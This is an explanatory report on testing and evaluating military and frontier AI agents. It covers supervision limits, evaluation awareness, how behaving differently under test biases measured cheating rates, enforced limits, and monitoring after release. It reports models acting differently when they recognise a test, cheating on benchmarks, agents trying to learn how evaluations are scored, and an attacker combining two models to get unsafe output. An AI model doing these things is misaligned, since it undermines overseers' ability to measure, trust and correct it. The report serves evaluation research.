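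An agent that plans operations may delegate supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. If each returns a sound plan based on a different timetable, the combined plan can fail even though every part passed its test. Testers who multiplied the agents' separate success rates, as they might for the stages of a target recognition system, would miss these conflicts.

Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on deliberate misuse. An attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

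Supervision can fail because the agent sets the pace. Suppose the agent that reassigns units makes 60 proposals an hour during a battle, and an officer needs three minutes to check one properly. The officer can check 20 an hour and must decide on the other 40 with almost no checking. A test with 10 proposals an hour would not reveal the problem. Neither would the approval rate, which rises both when the agent improves and when officers start approving out of habit. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record which proposals operators reject and why.

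*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that many military systems already depend on their operators to correct the machine's errors, and that testers generally don't check whether the operators do this. In its example, a system that is right 95% of the time may perform worse in practice than one that is right 90% of the time but works better with its operators. If operators catch a fifth of the first system's errors and three-quarters of the second's, the remaining error rates are 4% and 2.5%.

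### When a model recognises a test

Testers also assume that a system behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. The eight assumptions don't include this separately because it is so obvious for a missile, but it needs checking for a frontier model.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use, using 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Given a random record of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025) had reported scores of up to 83% overall and 95% on agent tasks, using a different set of records.

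These scores measure what models can recognise when someone asks. During an actual test, a model may never consider the question. Evaluators therefore also count how often models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test, but these counts can be misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models:

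| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned it unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

An evaluator who counted only the unprompted mentions would conclude that recognition had fallen by about four-fifths, but the answers to the direct question suggest that it more than tripled.

Researchers have also looked in models' internal activity for signs that they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in 6.5% of the model's turns, Anthropic found such signs although the model did not mention a test. The model mentioned a test in only 1.1% of turns.

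These internal measurements are uncertain. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to mark its answer with a symbol whenever it recognised a test. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none consistently predicted the symbol better than chance. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models and found almost no correlation between the internal signal and what the models wrote. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that different measures of recognition barely correlate, so an evaluator should state which measure a figure comes from.

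### How recognition biases the result

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a tester only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's mentions of being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But the most obvious tests may also contain the most obviously harmful requests, which a model would refuse whether or not it recognised the test.

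Experiments that change a model's reasoning or internal activity are more informative. In the studies that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often some models acted covertly, but had little or no effect on the answers of several open models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had shown "only modest behavioral effects". In peralice's experiment, by contrast, the one-line notice about a benchmark greatly reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating but hardly changed Fable 5.1's. The effect evidently depends on the model and the task, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction.

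Suppose an agent cheats in 5% of runs when it takes the task for real and in 1% when it recognises a test, and it recognises 60% of tests. The measured rate will be

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

If the agent never mistakes real work for a test, its cheating rate in use is 5%, almost twice the measured rate. More runs would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. With 100 independent runs, the margin of error would be about 3 points, so the confidence interval would probably include the true rate. With 10,000 runs, the margin would be 0.3 points and the interval would almost certainly exclude it.

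If the agent mentions a test in a tenth of the runs it recognises as tests, discarding those runs would raise the estimate only from 2.6% to 2.7%. A more realistic test, which the agent recognised in 30% of runs instead of 60%, would raise it to 3.8%.

Models can also mistake real use for a test, which makes the two settings more alike. Donnelly and colleagues found that in 9.5% of real conversations, the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the open model they started from, suggested that someone intended to evaluate it. The figure was only 14% on HarmBench, a standard safety test. Some of the real users may have been testing the model, though.

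The bias can also go the other way. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Some evaluators have chosen not to report results they can't interpret. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it withheld full results from three families of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised them as tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

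### Problems that military testers already face

Helmer and colleagues argue that testing AI has the same goals as testing older systems, and many of the same difficulties. Military testers already face opponents who adapt, operators who surprise the designers, and software that changes.

Military testers cannot list every move an enemy might make, so in a mock battle they let a live opponent choose and then sample the results. Evaluators can use the same method for AI behaviour that nobody can list in advance, by having people play an agent's users and attackers. This method does not help when a model recognises that it is being tested.

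Soldiers also know when they are in a test, and may try harder or follow the manual more closely. Military testers accept this bias, and can use several crews so that one crew's habits don't decide the result. Copies of a model don't vary as crews do, so if one behaves better in tests, the others probably do too, and adding copies won't average out the bias. However, testers can run thousands of copies, whereas Helmer and colleagues expect to recruit tens of human participants at best.

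Retesting after a software update works as long as someone knows the system has changed. It fails for the naval agent, which changes through its memory while its version number stays the same. The crew could reset the memory before each watch to restore the tested condition, but then the agent could no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, which was the reason for using it.

### Narrower claims

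Richard and colleagues conclude that the published record can't support broad claims about how such systems behave as a whole. They propose ten narrower claims that testers may be able to support as methods mature, including claims about bounded missions, measured variation between runs, and enforced limits.

Certifying a system only for a bounded mission narrows the claim that testing has to support. Developers of self-driving cars do this by stating the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. An army could likewise certify an agent to recommend supply routes but not to choose targets. The certificate might be well founded, but it would provide no evidence that the agent could do another job. The mission's limits are also harder to define in war, because the enemy chooses some of the conditions.

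Measuring variation between runs solves part of the problem. Testers keep the model, tools and starting memory fixed and repeat the same task many times, so they can report a range of outcomes instead of one. They need this range to tell whether a later change in results is more than the usual variation. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the variation between runs.

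The range applies only to the starting memory that testers used. They could treat memory as another factor and test the agent with no memory, a week of experience and a month of experience. This would show whether performance gets worse as memories build up, though it wouldn't cover every memory the agent might form.

Enforced limits are the most convincing reply, because they don't rely on the model to behave the same way in tests and in use. Separate software checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks a rule. It could, for example, stop the agent moving a protecting unit without an officer's approval. Testers can examine this software directly, and it applies the same rule whether or not the model recognises a test. They still have to check that it covers every route to the forbidden action. Rules also have to be precise, because software can check whether an officer approved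 a move but can't reliably check whether the move fits the commander's intent.

### Monitoring after release

Some evidence can come only from real use. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) recommends combining developmental and operational testing in repeated steps. Testers would begin in controlled settings, move to realistic but low-stakes work, and investigate any worrying behaviour in developmental testing before raising the stakes. This would give them evidence from real tasks while mistakes do little harm. They would still not know whether a model that behaves well when drafting documents will also behave well when planning an attack.

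Monitoring continues this process after release. Hodge and colleagues write that the safety argument for an autonomous system must include evidence that it will stay safe throughout its life. Operators therefore have to record violations that would invalidate the argument and plan how to respond to alerts. Richard and colleagues treat the decision to field an agent as a continuing one, with a named owner for the remaining uncertainty and conditions under which the evidence expires.

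They describe a way to detect changes like those in the naval agent's memory. Operators keep a frozen copy of the system as certified and regularly give it a sample of the working system's inputs. If the two systems' answers differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the working system has probably changed. The change may be an improvement, since the working system may have learned something useful, and the comparison can't show which answer is better. It also misses errors that both versions share.

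Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, for example by measuring how far a new input lies from the training data or how uncertain the model is about it. But Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also fail on inputs its training data covered. A traffic-sign detector may never learn a particular sign because its developers chose the settings with the best overall score. A monitor that looks only for unusual images could miss that failure.

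The method is probably harder to apply to a frontier model. The model's training data cover so many subjects that most requests resemble something in them, and the unfamiliar part may be a long sequence of steps that are each ordinary. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, false alarms are also a problem, just as they are for monitors that look for cheating. If one task in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one in 12 of its alarms will be correct.

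When a monitor flags no failures, the limit that operators can put on the failure rate depends on the share of failures the monitor catches. If it flags no harmful action in a million independent tasks, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in a million for a monitor that catches every failure and about 6 in a million for one that catches half. Operators can't calculate a limit unless they measure that share, either by planting known failures or by having people check a sample of unflagged tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

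Monitoring also covers only the work users have given the system. A company's coding agent may produce useful evidence within days, but a military planning agent may spend years on exercises before its first war. It may also recognise the exercises as tests.
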